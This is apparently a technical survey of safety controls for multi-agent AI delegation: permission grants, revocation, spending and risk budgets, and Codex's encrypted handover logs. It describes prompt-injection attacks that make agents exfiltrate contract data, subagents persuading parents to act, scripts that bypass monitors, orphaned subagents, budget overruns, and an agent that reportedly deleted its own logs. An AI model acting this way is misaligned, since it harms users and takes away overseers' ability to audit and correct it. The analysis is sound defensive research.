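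These protections also blocked legitimate work. Muruaga ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of task and attack and counted how often it completed the user's task. The "strict" setting refuses every action that needs a person's approval, while the "interactive" setting simulates a person who approves each one.

| Kind of work | No gateway | Strict | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
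| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Overall, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points in the strict setting and 8.6 in the interactive one. Simulated approval is instant, so the 8.6-point figure doesn't include the time a real person would spend giving it.

The attack benchmarks provide little evidence about delegation, because they test what a single agent can do with its tools. Progent, an earlier system for restricting an agent's tools, also stopped every attack in a matched comparison and completed about as many tasks. The evidence on handovers comes from 99 scripted scenarios with chains of two to eight handovers. All 99 gave the expected result, which shows that the program follows its rules but not that a company could write suitable roles for its own agents.

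### DelegateGuard and permissions tied to a purpose

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) limits where data may go and for what purpose. In its example, an agent summarizes a confidential contract and asks a subagent to format the result. The contract contains a malicious instruction to send all restrictive covenants to an outside web address before formatting.

In DelegateGuard, each agent holds a grant with seven parts:

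- its holder
- a purpose, such as "contract.summarize"
- the labels of the data it may handle, such as "contract.confidential"
- the operations it may perform
- the destinations it may send data to
- the number of further handovers it allows
- whether anyone has revoked it

A child's grant may be narrower than its parent's in any of these respects but never broader, and it must allow fewer further handovers. The formatter's grant contains the purpose "contract.summarize/format", the operations it needs, and one destination, the reply to the user. A monitor outside the model checks every action against the grant and blocks anything addressed to the outside address, whatever the formatter has read.

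#### Revoking a whole branch

Revoking a grant also revokes every grant below it. Suppose the user cancels the contract summary while the formatter is waiting in a queue. When the formatter starts, its own grant looks valid, but the monitor checks every grant back to the user and finds the cancelled one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls subagents that keep running after their supervisor has stopped "orphaned instances", and recommends interrupting agents mid-task when permissions change. OpenClaw's subagents, by contrast, can keep working under outdated tool rules.

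Revocation stops only actions that pass through the monitor. It does not kill a process or take back data the formatter has already sent. A script that opens its own network connection bypasses the monitor, so Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend blocking direct connections from the agents' environment.

#### Tests on five kinds of work

The researchers built 45 attacks on five kinds of work: email, calendars, contracts, code review and customer records. Each attack tried to send data to a forbidden destination, create a subagent with broader permissions or act after revocation. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. The attacks broke the rules by design, so this result mainly confirms that the code works as intended.

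They then gave the malicious instructions to two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. Larger models are more resistant. Muruaga cites a public competition in which attacks on 13 leading models succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time. But even a low success rate is a risk, because a tree with hundreds of subagents gives an attacker many attempts.

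The most useful test compared DelegateGuard with other defences on complete tasks, some of which passed through several agents. It ran each defence 45 times with an attack and 45 times without.

| Defence | Attacks that leaked data | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| List of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Rules on where labelled data may go | 20% | 100% |
| Blocking any output that contains the secret | 0% | 20% |
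| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

DelegateGuard did no better than a simple list of permitted destinations on leaks alone, but in ten other cases it blocked actions that the list allowed. In five of these, an agent tried to finish its work after the user had cancelled the task. In the other five, an agent tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination.

Its protection depends on the first grant in the chain. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to that grant, 30 of the 45 original attacks succeeded. Making the purpose too broad instead blocked all the legitimate actions. In these tests, trusted software created the first grant from templates, but in everyday use a company would have to write such templates for each kind of task.

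#### The leak that narrowing cannot stop

All the remaining leaks were in code review. The subagent had to post a comment that outsiders could read, and it also knew about a security flaw the company had not yet announced. DelegateGuard allowed it to post the comment, so the subagent could reveal the flaw in the text.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that every monitor of this kind that permits a harmless comment must also permit one containing a secret, if the rest of the request is unchanged. The monitor bases its decision on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and earlier grants, but not on the content or amount of data. Replacing the comment's text with a secret doesn't change anything the monitor checks, so it permits the request, and anyone who can read the comment learns the secret.

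The proof applies only to destinations that the agent is permitted to use and that outsiders can read. When the researchers treated every permitted destination as internal, the remaining leaks disappeared.

It also depends on the labels staying the same when the content changes. The monitor could keep secrets off a public page if trusted software labelled every secret correctly and the labels survived the model's rewriting. In the researchers' design, trusted software assigns the labels, but their hardest test assumed that the subagent declared its own. Even reliable labels would not have helped in the code-review example, because the subagent was allowed to send data with that label to the public comment.

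Blocking every output that contains a secret does not work in general either, because four of the five kinds of work legitimately involve sending confidential data to the user or an internal record. A company could instead inspect only content sent to public destinations and rely on the permissions it has granted everywhere else.

### Asking the parent to act

A subagent without a permission can still ask its parent to act for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the general pattern, in which an agent that has the permission treats another agent's request as legitimate. Members of the SPKI group made much the same argument against limits on delegation. In an agent tree, the subagent can put the request in its report, which goes to the parent anyway. If the formatter cannot reach the outside address, it can write in its report that the parent should send the covenants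 there.

Making the subagent ask still has some value, because the parent may refuse if the user wanted only a summary, and the monitor checks the parent's action too. But the parent is also a language model, and a malicious report may persuade it. DelegateGuard would then allow the transfer if the parent's own grant included the outside address. Muruaga's bans protect better against this, because the gateway keeps one history for the session. If the parent is banned from combining reading with sending, it cannot send anything once the subagent has read a file.

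*Proof-of-Continuity* proposes recording what a requester may cause as well as what it may do directly. The monitor would check actions the parent takes on a subagent's behalf against the subagent's limits, but wouldn't apply those limits to the parent's own work. This would solve the problem if the monitor could tell the two kinds of action apart. However, when a parent reads ten reports and then sends an email, the monitor can't reliably tell which text prompted the email. It could assume that every later action came from a subagent's request, but then a single report from a read-only subagent would make the parent read-only too.

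A parent agent that can hand out a permission but not use it can get around the restriction by starting a subagent with the permission and writing its instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists this as a variant of the confused deputy. The SPKI group considered the same restriction for keys and saw no benefit in it, because a holder could create a second key, grant the permission to that key and use it.

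A person can decide whether to allow the most harmful actions. Costello recommends requiring a user's approval before an agent changes records or sends email. In Muruaga's system, an approval covers one exact action, so permission to email one customer does not let an agent email another. Human approval works only while requests are rare enough for people to read them.

A request cannot gain more than the root agent's permissions, however many agents pass it upwards. Giving the root agent narrow permissions therefore protects the whole tree, even when a subagent persuades its parent to act on a request. In Costello's test, the administrator needed help with one ticket, but the agent started with all of the administrator's rights. If it had started with access to only that ticket, and could pass on no more than that, neither agent could have read the confidential ticket.

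## Budgets that subagents cannot copy

An agent with a budget of 100 units starts four subagents and gives each a ceiling of 80. Each ceiling is lower than the parent's budget, as it should be, but together the four subagents can spend 320 units. If each then starts four more, each with a ceiling of 60, the next layer can spend another 960.

Several agents can share permission to read a file because reading does not use the permission up, but they can spend each cent or token only once. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for signed agent credentials, does not account for this difference. A parent can state in a credential that its child may spend up to 50 cents, but the service that checks the credential keeps no running total. The program that runs the agents has to add up what all the children spend.

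### The conservation rule

To prevent this, a parent has to give up whatever it hands to its children. If agent *v* receives a balance *B*ᵥ, spends *s*ᵥ itself and hands a balance *B*ᵤ to each child *u*, then Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, requires

*s*ᵥ + Σ *B*ᵤ ≤ *B*ᵥ.

A parent with 100 units could keep 20 and give four children 20 each. It could not give them 80 each, because that would add up to 320.

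The rule limits spending across the whole tree, whatever its shape. When the inequalities for all agents are added together, each balance that a parent gives a child appears on the left as given and on the right as received, so it cancels. The remaining inequality limits the total spending of all agents to the root's balance. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga compares each agent only with its parent, so that proof does not limit what siblings spend together.

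### Dividing the budget or sharing it

A harness can apply the rule by dividing the budget in advance, as in the allocations Heo describes for Linux, or by keeping one ledger for the whole tree and checking every withdrawal against it. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) compared these methods using three subagents that each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. Each call cost 23 units (thousandths of a cent), but the program reserved 31 to be safe.

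| Method | Budget | Subagents that ran | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ledger without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared ledger with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Equal division | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal division | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Without a lock, all three subagents checked the balance before any had recorded its spending, so each saw 60 units and went ahead. This happened in all 30 trials, but the trials were nearly identical, so they provide little more evidence than one would. With a lock, each subagent checked the balance and reserved the money in a single step, so the second found only 29 units left.

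Equal division also kept the total within the budget, but with a budget of 60 units, each subagent got 20, too few for one call. The shared ledger wasted less, because after the first call it would have had 37 units left, enough for a second subagent if one had waited and tried again.

Khan also wrote a budget in Rust that a program cannot copy. Code that hands the budget to a child and then uses it again does not compile. A correctly locked counter stayed within the cap equally well, so the benefit of the Rust version is that it protects against programmers forgetting the lock. The mistake is fairly common. Khan collected 110 reports and requests about budgets from 21 agent projects, including 63 confirmed overruns, and put 11 of the 110 in a category for parallel delegation. But the Rust check works only inside one program, so it would not cover an agent that starts another with "claude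 -p".

The harness should enforce a shared budget, because showing agents how much they have used does not reliably keep them within it. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, studied teams of three agents with a shared limit of 20 command runs. The teams exceeded the limit in all five trials, by about a factor of three. When Heng showed them the live count, they still exceeded it in four of five. When the harness kept the count and refused the 21st command, every team stopped at 20, and average progress on the task did not fall. Five trials are too few to detect a small loss of progress, but the difference in overruns is large.

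Some designs combine the methods. *FactGate* (2026), a gateway that limits how much data agents can see, gives each child a lower ceiling and keeps one total for the whole family of tasks. A child can obtain new data only while the family's total stays within that child's own ceiling, so the four subagents with ceilings of 80 could use 80 units together instead of 320. In *L3M* (2026), a harness for agents that extend themselves, a child's budget is a loan from its parent, and the harness refuses any request that exceeds the loan.

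### Payments that may still go through

Returning unused money is harder when agents run on different machines. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget of two payments and two workers, A and B, who get one each:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. The program managing the workers gives up on A and returns A's payment to the pool.
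4. B receives the returned payment and spends it.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The budget allowed two payments, but the workers made three, even though every allocation followed the conservation rule. A longer timeout would not solve this, because the manager cannot tell a failed payment from one whose confirmation is late.

Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money reserved until the payment service confirms that the payment went through, or proves that it did not and never will. If neither happens, the money stays reserved permanently, which protects the limit but leaves part of the budget unusable.

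If two machines lose contact, neither can safely spend the last unit from a shared ledger, because the other might spend it too. Each can still spend any budget it received in advance. Dividing the budget therefore lets agents keep working through a network failure, while a shared ledger makes better use of the budget when the connection is good. Zhu and Wang checked their protocol with formal models and by deliberately crashing test programs, but not in a live agent system.

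### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, attach a budget to every task an agent takes on. They begin with a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Their contract has seven parts:

- the input the agent receives
- the output it must deliver, with a minimum quality
- the tools and skills it may use
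- its resource limits, such as tokens, web searches and dollars
- its time limit
- the criteria for success
- the conditions that end the contract early

An agent that delegates work writes a contract for each subagent, and the subagents' budgets may not add up to more than the agent's own. The agent first sets aside a reserve, typically 10–15%. It can divide the rest equally, by expected difficulty, or by what the subagents request. With 100,000 tokens and a reserve of 10,000, three subagents could get 30,000 each. If the first finishes after using 12,000, the other 18,000 go back to the reserve, which then holds 28,000 for any subagent that runs short.

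As with other token limits, a model call already under way can exceed the budget. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the harness stopped it. They still report no violations of the conservation rule in 50 trials, because they applied the rule to the budgets they assigned rather than to the tokens agents used. The whole job was limited to 100,000 tokens, so even a 15% reserve (15,000 tokens) would not have covered the 16,000-token overrun if the other agents had used their full shares.

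Khan avoids such overruns by reserving the highest possible cost before each call and returning the unspent part afterwards. This ties up money, since the default estimate reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. Khan also warns that the method is unreliable for models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the output cap does not limit.

#### What the experiments found

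Ye and Tan's largest experiment used 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and another tested it and asked for revisions. Contracts limited the pair to 50,000 tokens and three rounds per problem. Without contracts, the pair had six rounds and no token limit.

| | With contracts | Without contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Standard deviation | About 3,200 | About 73,000 |
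| Problems solved | 37 of 70 | 42 of 70 |

Without contracts, the standard deviation was twice the average, which suggests that a few runaway cases account for much of the difference in cost. The difference in problems solved could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13), but the test had only 70 problems, so the contracts may also have reduced the number solved. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the token budget, because the agents with contracts also had fewer rounds and could see how much they had left.

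The 50 trials that tested conservation used a researcher, an analyst and a report writer. Quality varied much less among runs with contracts, mainly because one run without them failed completely. In one smaller experiment, agents with contracts used 23% fewer tokens to write crisis messages of similar quality. In another, agents with more time and reasoning effort solved 86% of logic puzzles instead of 70%.

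None of the experiments let subagents start subagents, so they support limits on loops and on a single layer of workers. The argument for limiting deeper trees depends on the arithmetic. Khan later compared Agent Contracts with the Rust budget and a locked counter under a cap that allowed some calls, and all three stayed within the cap.

### A budget for the risk of harm

A token budget counts reading a file the same as deleting a database if both use the same number of tokens. Wang's Progressive Risk Vesting adds a second budget that limits the chance that a job causes serious harm.

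In Wang's example, a coding agent has to repair a live service. It starts subagents to find the fault and write a fix, and some of them start others. Most work on a disposable copy of the code, where they cannot affect the service, but eventually one asks to deploy its fix. Wang therefore distinguishes the sandbox tree, which contains every agent that explores and computes, from the authority tree, which contains only those that may do something irreversible.

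Starting a sandboxed agent uses computing power but none of the risk budget. When an agent requests authority to act, a program outside the agents, which Wang calls the governor, estimates the risk and deducts it from the budget before granting permission. If too little of the budget is left, the governor refuses the request. The deduction is permanent once the agent is able to act, and a second attempt requires another deduction.

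#### Why the total risk stays within the budget

Let δ be the risk budget for the whole job, such as 5%. The governor numbers the requests it approves and charges the *i*th an allowance *a*ᵢ. Let *H*ᵢ be the event that this action causes the harm, and let *F*ᵢ₋₁ be everything the governor could observe before approving it. Wang requires that

P(*H*ᵢ | *F*ᵢ₋₁) ≤ *a*ᵢ and Σ *a*ᵢ ≤ δ.

In words, each allowance must be at least as high as the real risk, given everything known at the time, and the allowances must fit within the budget. The theorem then states that the chance of any harm during the job is at most δ. The proof has three steps:

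1. By the union bound, the chance that at least one event happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The chance of any harm is therefore at most Σ P(*H*ᵢ).
2. Each P(*H*ᵢ) is the average of P(*H*ᵢ | *F*ᵢ₋₁) over all possible histories, so it is at most the average of *a*ᵢ.
3. The allowances never add up to more than δ in any history, so their average total cannot either.

This holds for the first *n* actions whatever *n* is, so it also holds for a tree of any size. The actions need not be independent. If five actions each have a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 4.9% if they are independent, 5% if no two can cause harm together, and 1% if they always cause harm together. All three are within a budget of 5%.

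#### How choosing a branch breaks the estimate

The theorem fails if the governor uses an average risk for agents that are riskier than average. Suppose half the candidate fixes are harmless and the other half cause harm 2% of the time. A monitor that reports a 1% risk for each candidate is right on average. But the parent does not pick candidates at random. It may ask to deploy the fixes that touch a difficult part of the system, because only a live test can show whether they work. If those fixes are all from the second group, each carries a 2% risk.

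After five such deployments, the job has used its 5% budget on the ledger, but the real chance of harm is 9.6% if the failures are independent. A recursive system can repeat this selection at every level. The condition on *F*ᵢ₋₁ prevents this because the allowance must reflect what the parent knew when it chose.

### When authority multiplies

Wang also models what happens if nothing limits the number of agents with authority. Each such agent generates *m* candidates on average, and each candidate receives authority with probability *s*. The reproduction number is

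*R* = *m* × *s*,

the average number of new agents with authority that each existing one produces. Epidemiologists use the same idea for the number of people each patient infects.

With four candidates and a 0.2 chance of authority, *R* is 0.8. The expected number of agents with authority, including the root, is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

If each agent carries a 1% risk, an average tree of five agents would use a 5% budget. Some trees may be much larger, so the governor still has to check the remaining budget before every action.

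Raising the chance of authority to 0.3 increases *R* to 1.2, and the sum no longer converges. The table gives the chance of harm somewhere in the tree if every agent generates exactly four candidates, failures are independent and nothing limits depth.

| Chance that one agent causes harm | *R* = 0.8 | *R* = 1 | *R* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6% | 15.3% | 43.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% | 40.5% |
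| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1.6% | 40.2% |

When *R* is below 1, cutting each agent's risk tenfold cuts the whole tree's risk about tenfold. When *R* is 1, the tree's risk falls only with the square root of each agent's risk. Above 1, the tree's risk barely falls, because some trees never stop growing (about 40% of them at *R* = 1.2), and in an endless tree even a very rare failure eventually happens.

Real trees are finite, and a depth limit removes this floor. With *R* = 1.2 and three layers below the root, the expected number of agents with authority is 1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.73, or about 5.4, so the chance of harm is at most about 5.4 times that of one agent. A depth limit is therefore more useful against this kind of growth than against wide fan-out, provided agents cannot reset their depth by starting new sessions.

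Independence is the weaker assumption, because agents in one tree often run the same model and read the same files. If there is a 2% chance that they share a flaw that causes the harm, making each agent safer in other respects cannot bring the total risk of harm below 2%.

#### What the simulations can show

Wang's numerical studies involve no language models. The first solves the branching model with a random number of candidates. At a risk of 0.5% per agent, the chance of harm in the tree is 1.2% for *R* = 0.6 and 51.9% for *R* = 1.4. Cutting the risk per agent to 0.001% only lowers the chance for *R* = 1.4 to 51.1%.

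The second study tests whether charging for authority gives better results than charging for each new agent. In 200,000 simulated jobs, a parent generated candidates of varying quality, scored them with some error and activated the one with the highest score. With a risk budget of 5% and a charge of 1%, charging at creation allowed at most five candidates. Charging at activation allowed any number, and 14 worked best in the half of the jobs that Wang used for tuning. In the other half, generating 14 candidates raised the average result from 0.697 to 0.737, about 6%, after a deduction for the extra candidates.

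The size of the gain depends on Wang's choice of alternative, which never refunds the charge for a discarded candidate. With refunds, a parent could start five candidates, keep the best and replace the others, reaching 14 candidates in four rounds. The simulation assumes that the sandbox is perfect and that the 1% charge is correct, so it provides no evidence on whether real agents would be safer.

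A system with a risk budget also needs a way to withdraw authority. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) makes this point about agents that replace and copy themselves, whose old copies may keep permissions that their replacements have also received.

### Who can estimate the risk

Wang's theorem assumes valid risk estimates, which are hard to obtain. To show with 95% confidence that an action causes harm less than 0.1% of the time, a company would need about 3,000 independent trials with no failures. The trials would have to match the actions agents select in practice, and a new model could make the results out of date.

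The agents themselves are poor candidates for estimating the risk. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict at each step of a task how much more budget they would need. In all 20 combinations of model and type of task, the models underestimated more often than they overestimated. In runs that eventually failed, more than 70% of their predictions still treated the task as achievable after they had used 60% of the budget. Predictions of token use are easier to check than predictions of rare disasters, so there is little reason to trust agents' estimates of disaster risk. An agent seeking permission also has a reason to report a low risk.

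*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) instead proposes a trusted service that prices actions using descriptions of each tool and later compares those prices with actual losses. The service charges unrecognized actions at the highest rate that could apply. This approach is most practical for purchases and payments, where a company can measure how much money it failed to recover.

Mohammadi simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000 for a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a price alert prompted many of them to buy at once, every order was within its agent's limit, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times the total it had accepted. A shared risk ledger kept exposure within that total in all 300 runs.

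The ledger worked well only when its prices were accurate. When Mohammadi set them at half the correct level, exposure exceeded the limit in 32% of runs without any warning. At four times the correct level, the agents could carry out only 5% of the purchases they proposed, measured by value. That is a serious failure, but the owner would notice it immediately. When the alert also made losses harder to recover, prices that were correct for normal conditions became too low, and 59% of runs exceeded the limit.

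Shared causes of this kind are common. In records from an existing test of attacks on agents, Mohammadi found that a single planted instruction led to the same outside action in 84% of runs on average. Wang's condition accounts for this in principle, because the history includes earlier failures. The governor should therefore raise its price after the first sign of an attack, but it may have approved many requests by then.

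An owner who has no credible probabilities can still deduct the same amount from the budget for every dangerous action. A 5% budget with a 1% deduction then allows five such actions per job. This no longer guarantees a particular level of risk, but it directly limits the number of deployments and payments, however many agents take part.

### When the budget runs out

An agent stopped in the middle of a task may leave files half-edited and its findings unreported to its parent. Allowing it one more call to tidy up would break the limit, and the extra calls would add up across hundreds of subagents. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) instead reserves part of the budget at the start for a written handover. With a budget of 100,000 tokens, a harness could reserve 5,000 and refuse any ordinary call that might use them.

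*Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a system for long tasks, describes a similar procedure for time limits. As a subagent approaches its deadline, the system prompts it to consolidate its findings. The system then makes one last model call without tools, so the subagent can report a partial result but cannot start anything new. It forcibly stops the subagent only if this fails.

The harness can also save work without the agent's help. *MemMux* (2026), a tool for running several coding agents on one machine, saves an agent's uncommitted changes before killing its processes for using too much memory. In the one reported trial, the agent reached 132% of its memory budget and its changes survived.

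Stopping earlier would often be better. Lin and colleagues tested a rule that ends a run when the agent judges the task impossible. The rule saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs, but the success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A subagent that stops early can return its unused balance, which the parent can use for another approach. If the subagent needs more, the parent can transfer some of its own balance or ask the user, but the harness should not raise the limit automatically. The harness should also keep money reserved for any payment whose outcome is unknown, as Zhu and Wang recommend.

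An agent that runs out of risk budget can still finish and test a fix in a sandbox, then leave the deployment to a person. In Wang's design, a person's approval does not bypass the budget, because the request goes back to the governor, which estimates the risk again and deducts it from the budget. Mohammadi lets an authorized person grant a separate, recorded exception. This is more practical in an emergency, but the original budget no longer limits the total risk, so the number of exceptions needs its own limit.

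## Tracing who is responsible in a delegation chain

A shared ledger can show that a subagent spent $40 or deployed a fix, but not why it did so. To find out, the owner needs to read the instruction the subagent received from its parent agent. Codex users could read these instructions until June 2026, when OpenAI began encrypting them.

### The missing instruction in Codex

Codex keeps a log of each session on the user's computer. *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) compares a log entry from before the change of 5 June with one from after it. The old entry contained the parent agent's message, "Review the authentication changes and report regressions," while the new one contains only encrypted text. *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex still has a field for the readable text but leaves it empty.

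An instruction now takes this route:

1. The parent's model writes the instruction on OpenAI's servers, which encrypt it and send it to the user's computer.
2. Codex stores the encrypted text, which it cannot read.
3. When Codex starts the subagent, it sends the same text back to OpenAI.
4. OpenAI's servers decrypt it and pass it to the subagent's model.

OpenAI can therefore read the instruction, but the user cannot. The rest of the log remains readable, including the subagent's commands, the files it changed and its final report. If a subagent deletes the wrong file, the user can see the deletion but not whether the parent asked for it. The remedy depends on which agent was at fault, since a parent that gives bad instructions may need a better prompt, while a subagent that misreads good ones may need a more capable model or narrower permissions. A program meant to check instructions before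 subagents carry them out cannot read them either.

The encryption applies only to the second version of Codex's multi-agent tools, but some models require that version. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that GPT-5.5 did so for a while, even when users had switched it off. OpenAI has apparently reversed this, but the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, still require encryption, while the smallest, Luna, uses readable instructions. Several developers reported that handovers failed because OpenAI's servers could not decrypt the message, in some cases even when the parent and subagent used the same model.

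OpenAI did not give a reason for the change. The Decoder discusses the possibility that OpenAI may want to stop competitors from training their models on the instructions, or to pass the instructions between requests without storing readable text on its own servers. Codex already receives encrypted versions of the model's reasoning and its summaries of long conversations.

If the purpose is to keep the text from competitors, a readable copy on the user's computer would defeat it, but if the purpose is privacy, the copy would do no harm because OpenAI would not have to store it.

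### A readable copy for the user

Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, objected in a 13 June bug report, *Regression*, that the change had removed the readable record of tasks. According to Vaughan, Remizov proposed that the parent send two versions of each instruction, an encrypted one for the subagent and a readable one for the local log. Codex would reject any call that left the readable version empty. Users could instead keep the current encryption without a readable copy, or turn encryption off.

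Storage would not be an obstacle. Remizov suggested a limit of 8 KiB per message, so the opening instructions for a tree of 155 subagents would take up at most about 1.2 MB.

A weakness of the proposal is that the parent's model writes both versions and Codex cannot compare them. A model could write "review the login code" for the log and give the subagent a different task. An honest model might also shorten the readable version and leave out a detail that later matters. OpenAI could prevent both problems by having its servers make the readable copy from the text they encrypt. Without encryption, neither problem arises, because the log contains the text the subagent receives.

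An OpenAI contributor declined the requested change, saying that the protocol "remains under development" (Vaughan, 2026, *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*). Two days later, Vaughan wrote that OpenAI had given no official response, perhaps not counting the contributor's comment as one. The issue was still open on 27 July.

Users who need a readable record can run multi-agent work on Luna. On Sol and Terra, they can use a hook to log each subagent's task name, which OpenAI does not encrypt, but the name may be too short to be useful. They can also tell the parent agent to write a summary to a file before it starts a subagent, but this depends on the parent following the instruction.

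### What a usable record contains

Suppose Maya asks the main agent to free up disk space. It starts subagent A, which starts subagent B, and B deletes test results from the day before. A complete record of the handovers might look like this:

| Agent | Started by | Instruction | May delete | Budget | Process group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Maya | "Remove old test results" | Anything in the results folder | $10 | job |
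| Subagent A | Main agent | "Delete test results more than 30 days old" | Anything in the results folder | $4 | job/A |
| Subagent B | Subagent A | "Empty the results folder" | Anything in the results folder | $1 | job/A/B |

Maya can see that A left the 30-day rule out of its instruction to B. If Codex had encrypted the instructions, she would know only that B had deleted the files and might wrongly conclude that B had ignored the rule.

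The last column lets her stop part of the tree. On Linux, killing the cgroup job/A ends A, B and any programs they left running, while the main agent continues. This works only if each subagent runs its programs in its own cgroup. The record would also need to list any access tokens and cloud machines the subagents had obtained, because killing local processes doesn't revoke the tokens or shut down the machines.

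The permissions in the record are useful during the job too. If Maya withdraws one, she can see which running agents still hold it.

The harness should write each entry before it starts the subagent and store the record where the agents cannot change it. In the 826 Codex tasks case, the agent reportedly deleted most of its own logs. OpenAI describes settings for Codex that administrators can enforce and users cannot override. A requirement to keep delegation records would fit well among them.

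Existing identifiers provide only part of such a record. OpenAI's API labels each output with the name of the agent that produced it, such as "/root" for the main agent. Lambda's lineage header and OAuth's list of actors can pass a chain from one service to another, but neither includes the instruction given at each step.

A complete record can expose confidential information, since instructions may quote contracts or customer messages. This is a particular problem when agents from several companies work together. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests that a trusted service could confirm an agent's progress without showing its raw logs to the company that delegated the work. That company would then rely on the service to find out what had gone wrong.

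Some companies may have a legal duty to keep records. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, and Vaughan argues that Codex's encryption may leave companies in regulated industries unable to meet this requirement. The argument is weaker for ordinary coding, because Article 12 covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants.

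### Cause, authority and liability

Maya's record helps establish which agent caused the files to be deleted, who authorised the deletion and who is liable for the loss.

B ran the command, but A caused the mistake by leaving out the 30-day rule. The main agent also contributed by giving A permission to delete everything in the folder when A needed to delete only old files.

Maya authorised the removal of old test results but not recent ones. A permission check would still have approved B's command, because every agent in the chain was allowed to delete anything in the folder. The record therefore has to include both the instruction and the permission, since either one alone would misrepresent what Maya had agreed to.

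Liability depends on law and contracts. A subagent cannot pay compensation, so any claim would be against a person or company, such as Maya, her employer or the software's supplier. The record would be useful evidence in such a dispute but could not settle it.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes keeping responsibility and authority in separate records. An ownership record links an agent to the person who is accountable for it. A delegation record, signed by that person, gives the agent a permission for a limited time. For example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two dates. The permission expires after the second date, but Alice remains accountable for the agent. If the agent trades a day late, the records show that she is accountable for a trade she did not authorise.

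Permission can also depend on several people or on circumstances. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes delegations that are valid only if, for example, three of five managers approve, or only while the work takes place in the EU. The system checks the whole chain of delegations each time an agent acts, because a condition that held at the start may no longer hold. A record of who authorised an action must therefore include the original approval and the result and time of that check.

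### Instructions that nobody questions

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that delegation should transfer responsibility along with the task. They define "intelligent delegation" as a series of decisions about who does what, with what authority, within what limits and on what grounds for trust. Their proposed framework is based largely on research into human organizations.

One idea they borrow is the "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a person carries out without thinking critically about them. For a current AI model, they argue, this zone includes almost anything that does not trigger its safety rules. In a long chain, a small misunderstanding can pass from agent to agent because each treats the instruction it receives as acceptable. For example, B's instruction to empty a folder breaks no safety rule, and B has no reason to suspect that A left anything out.

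The researchers want agents to stop and ask when an instruction is permissible but ambiguous. B could ask A, or Maya directly, whether to keep recent results. This requires agents to recognize ambiguity, and the paper notes that models are often overconfident and may be reluctant to challenge a request. Too many questions would also wear Maya out. The researchers point out that one person can reliably oversee only a limited number of agents, depending on the task.

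They also propose that an agent should delegate a task only if someone can verify the result. If a task is too subjective or complex to verify, the agent should divide it until each part has a suitable test. For Maya's job, a simple program could check that no file less than 30 days old had disappeared. The check would work even if B's instruction was wrong, provided the program got the rule from Maya's request and not from A.

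This rule could make the other problem worse, because dividing a task repeatedly may add layers of subagents, and part of the instruction could be lost at each layer. A harness could avoid some of this extra risk by having one parent divide the task into many small parts, instead of having each subagent divide its own share again. Some tasks, including much open-ended research, also cannot be divided into verifiable parts.

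### Dividing responsibility by formula

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) proposes calculating each agent's share of responsibility from how much authority it passes on. At each handover, a number *α* between 0 and 1 gives the fraction of decision authority that the next agent receives. That agent can only make recommendations when *α* is 0 and acts without review when *α* is 1.

The agent at position *j* in the chain gets the share

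*w*ⱼ = *α*₁ × *α*₂ × … × *α*ⱼ × (1 − *α*ⱼ₊₁),

which is the authority that reached it, minus the part it passed on. The last agent keeps everything it received.

Suppose Maya passes 90% of her authority over the decision to the main agent. The main agent then passes 80% of its authority to A, and A passes half of its own to B.

| Holder | Authority received | Share of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
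| Maya | 100% | 10% |
| Main agent | 90% | 18% |
| Subagent A | 72% | 36% |
| Subagent B | 36% | 36% |

The agents' shares add up to *α*₁, here 90%, rather than always to 1, as Sun states, because the formula leaves out whoever is at the root. Adding Maya's 10% brings the total to 1. The omission matters because the person at the root is usually the one a company or court would want to identify.

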